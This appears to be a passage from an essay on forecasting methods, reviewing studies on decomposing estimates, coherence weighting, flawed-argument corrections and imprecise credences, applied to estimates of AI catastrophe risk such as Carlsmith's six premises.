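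Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated components such as the population, family size and the share of families with cameras, which the researchers then combined. The decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate in 9 of 13 comparisons and less accurate in one. For the weight of tobacco produced in a year, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

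MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that decomposition can also make estimates less accurate. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or in parts. Six of the ten quantities were in the millions or billions. Decomposition reduced the average error for five of those six but increased it for three of the four smaller quantities.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimates off by | Decomposed estimates off by |
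|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | Factor of 93 | Factor of 1.9 |
| World wheat production in a year | 4.2 billion bushels | Factor of 46 | Factor of 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | Factor of 7.8 | Factor of 11 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 1.4 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 20 |
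| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | Factor of 4.9 | Factor of 47 |

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement for the large quantities as about twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a smaller result, with the middle two of the six improvements being factors of 1.7 and 6.6.

Decomposition worked badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, and their errors were not independent. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the total. Carlsmith's first premise probably passes that test, because people can measure AI progress. It is much less clear that the chance of humanity losing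 control after a trillion dollars of damage is easier to judge than the whole risk.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who used decomposition expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were.

### Tests on probabilities

Fewer studies have tested decomposition on probabilities. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. For the decomposed version, a student considered a related event, gave one probability assuming it was true and another assuming it was false, and estimated how likely the event was. The researchers combined these three answers with the law of total probability. They gave the questionnaire twice to see how much the answers varied. The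 decomposed probabilities were steadier and more accurate than the direct ones, partly because combining several answers reduced random error.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, had already derived how this random error depends on the components. A simplified version shows the main idea. Let *p* be the probability of the related event, *a* the probability of the outcome if it happens and *b* the probability if it doesn't. If each number has an independent error with a standard deviation of *s*, the combined answer has a standard deviation of about

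*s* × √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)² + (*a* − *b*)²)

When *p* is 50%, *a* is 40% and *b* is 20%, the error in the answer is 0.73*s*, so errors of 10 points in each part produce an error of about 7 points. The answer is then roughly an average of two guesses, and their errors partly cancel. When *p* is 90%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, the error is 1.14*s*, which is worse than a direct estimate with an error of *s*. Nearly all the weight is then on one guess, and the answer also depends heavily on the uncertain 90%.

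A forecaster therefore has to choose the related event carefully. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, found that if she knows the probabilities of such events fairly precisely, this choice resembles a pollster's decision about how to divide voters into groups before sampling them. Adding more events doesn't always help. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) identifies cases where decomposition is always desirable, cases where it never is, and cases where it is desirable only near the best number of events.

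These results support weighted averages much more than chains like Carlsmith's, in which proportional errors accumulate. With the noise assumed earlier, a six-stage product typically varies by a factor of 1.8, so it has less random error than a direct estimate only if the direct estimate varies by more. That may well be true for a risk as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe.

The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for studies that multiplied the probabilities of required stages and compared the result with a direct forecast, but found very little. It quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research, which says many proposals for decomposition rested partly on "an act of faith". The post suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, choosing at random whether to decompose each one. A sample that small would reveal only a large difference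 between the methods, and the questions would have to resolve soon, but the test would still be more direct than those the post found.

### Trusting the more coherent forecasters

Another option is to give more weight to forecasters whose probabilities are consistent with each other. Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), with 58 students and 60 topics. On one topic, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either man was. The first two answers should add up to the third. The researchers adjusted each student's answers to the nearest consistent set, and gave less weight to students whose answers needed a larger adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

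One formula for the weight is e^(−*β* × distance), where a higher *β* penalizes incoherence more. Someone who answers 30%, 30% and 90% needs to move each answer by 10 points to become coherent, to 40%, 40% and 80%, which is a distance of 0.17. If *β* is 10, she gets a weight of 0.18, and a coherent person gets 1.

*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same data after adjusting everyone's answers, to isolate the effect of the weighting. The weighting reduced the average error by at most 21.4%, and worked better when many other questions separated the related statements. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without trying, but a student who is guessing has to remember her earlier guesses. Coherence was therefore a sign of knowing that particular answer. Weighting students by their coherence on other topics helped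 much less, and made almost no difference when they answered related questions one after another.

The method can also give too much weight to uninformative answers. Collins and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle. Some people's answers were coherent only because they had put every probability near 50%, and giving nearly all the weight to the most coherent answers sometimes made the group's estimates less accurate.

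Carlsmith's reviewers are a poor group for this method because most of them probably multiplied their credences to get their totals, which would make the weights nearly equal. For coherence to be informative, an organiser would have to ask for the total first and put unrelated questions between the parts. Even then, someone who gave 0% to every stage and to the total would count as perfectly coherent.

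### The chance that the argument is flawed

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) pointed out, in *Probing the Improbable*, that a risk estimate usually depends on an argument that might be wrong. A calculation gives the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. To get the overall probability, a forecaster also needs to consider the other case:

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed)

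Suppose an argument for a 0.2% risk has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then 0.2% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 1.18%, nearly six times the original estimate. The same correction hardly changes an estimate that was already near 10%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.002% | 1.002% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 90.1% |

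With these inputs, the overall risk cannot fall below 1%, however low an argument's estimate is. The 25-fold gap between estimates of 0.2% and 5% shrinks to less than fivefold. Very high estimates change too. In the last row, the chance of survival rises from 1% to 9.9%.

One objection is that the answer now depends mostly on a guess about the risk in the flawed case. In the example, that case contributes 1 of the 1.18 percentage points, and the original calculation contributes the other 0.18 whatever the guess. If the risk in the flawed case were 1%, the total would be 0.28%, and if it were 50%, the total would be 5.18%.

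A forecaster can make the guess less arbitrary by asking what she would believe if she had never seen the argument. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used ten stages to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, while the judges of the contest they entered had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Someone who would otherwise say 30%, and who sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, should say about 3.4%.

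If she has two breakdowns, the formula can become a weighted average. If Carlsmith's premises give 5%, another breakdown gives 15%, and she puts 70% trust in the first, her estimate is 5% × 70% + 15% × 30% = 8%. This works only if she would still believe the 15% after learning that the first argument was flawed. If both breakdowns depend on the same mistaken view of how AI will develop, she would need a new estimate in place of the 15%.

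### Gaps that change a decision

Whether a disagreement between estimates matters depends on the decision. A precaution that halves the risk and costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would is worth taking if the risk is above 2%, because it then removes more than one percentage point of risk. Estimates of 5% and 15% both justify the precaution, so the gap between them doesn't affect the decision. The gap between 1% and 5% does, because only the higher estimate justifies it. If the precaution cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and both of those estimates would justify it.

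When the threshold lies inside the gap, we can calculate the value of finding out which estimate is right. In this table, the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and the precaution as a loss of 1.

| | Expected cost if the risk is 1% | Expected cost if the risk is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Someone who considers the two estimates equally likely should take the precaution, for an average cost of 2.5. If she could first learn which estimate was right, she would do nothing if it was 1% and take the precaution if it was 5%, for an average cost of 2.25. Settling the disagreement would therefore be worth 0.25, a quarter of what the precaution costs.

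The threshold is also uncertain. If the precaution reduces the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. Settling how well a precaution works can therefore matter more than whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates at all, because nothing supports them. Insurers can estimate accident rates from past accidents, and astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events.

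Forecasters' estimates also differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Months of discussion changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce such estimates. The two leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

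They doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can settle the matter. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

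Those figures are much lower if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then mostly affects them equally. A similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions for either score, and only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. That is still a lot of questions about rare events, and someone who forecasts them well might be no better than anyone else at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

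Narayanan and Kapoor also expected to see little evidence that could change people's minds. Their expectation is now less true of the early stages of a decomposition. During 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because of evidence of faster AI progress. But nobody has comparable measurements of whether people could stop an AI takeover.

Their strongest argument applies even if the estimates are accurate. A government that imposes burdens on people should be able to explain why, and a number that reflects someone's intuition is not much of an explanation. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect those restrictions to increase the risk.

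The gap between decompositions doesn't matter for a policy that meets this condition. If a precaution costs 1 and brings 1.2 in other benefits, such as better computer security, it is worth taking whether the risk is 0% or 15%. But the condition rules out the precaution with a 2% threshold if it has no other benefits, even for someone whose decompositions all give 5% or more. In practice, it excludes every policy that an estimate of zero would exclude. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions, so policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase a risk they consider impossible to estimate.

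The argument that better estimates would hardly change decisions is stronger when the stakes are extreme. Some people count every life that might ever exist as part of what extinction would destroy. On that view, the loss would be so large that almost any precaution is justified even at a probability close to zero, and a risk of 1% justifies the same drastic measures as a risk of 5%. Improving the estimate would hardly affect the decision. People would disagree instead about how to value future lives and whether to follow expected value when the stakes are so large.

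### Ranges and imprecise credences

A forecaster who can't choose between 5% and 15% may prefer to report both. She should explain that the range only spans the estimates from two of her methods, because readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. If the methods share an error, the right answer could be well outside the range.

She might instead mean that she has no single credence. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probabilities, here everything from 5% to 15%. She will therefore pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, and she won't sell one for less than $15. Nobody can exploit the gap between her estimates, because she won't buy or sell at prices in between.

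It is harder to avoid deciding about a precaution, since doing nothing is also a choice. If the threshold for taking it is 2%, every probability in her range of 5% to 15% supports the precaution, and if the threshold is 20%, none does. In both cases she can decide without settling on a precise figure. With a threshold of 10%, the range is still an honest description of her uncertainty, but her decision depends on what further rule she adopts. Under a cautious rule, she might plan for the worst case and act as if the risk were 15%. Under a rule that requires strong evidence before anyone spends money, she would act as if it were 5%. If she considers both ends equally likely, she is back to a single estimate of 10%, which is exactly the threshold.

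### Using the parts without trusting the total

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and said he mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that would help people debate them. He didn't think the instability justified refusing to estimate, because people who try to influence the future are in effect betting on it, whether or not they write down a forecast. A decomposition can help the debate by showing where people disagree, even if nobody trusts the final probability. His six premises did this fairly well with the superforecasters, who disagreed with him mainly about the later premises.

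The parts can also affect a decision even when the totals agree. Suppose two people both put the risk of a takeover at 18% if companies build a powerful enough AI. One gives a 45% chance that the AI is misaligned and a 40% chance that a misaligned AI takes over. The other gives 20% and 90%. A containment programme would lower the chance that a misaligned AI takes over by 20 percentage points. For the first person, this cuts the total risk by 9 points, to 45% × 20% = 9%. For the second, it cuts the risk by only 4 points, to 20% × 70% = 14%. If running the programme would be 5% as bad as a takeover, the first person should support it and the second should not.
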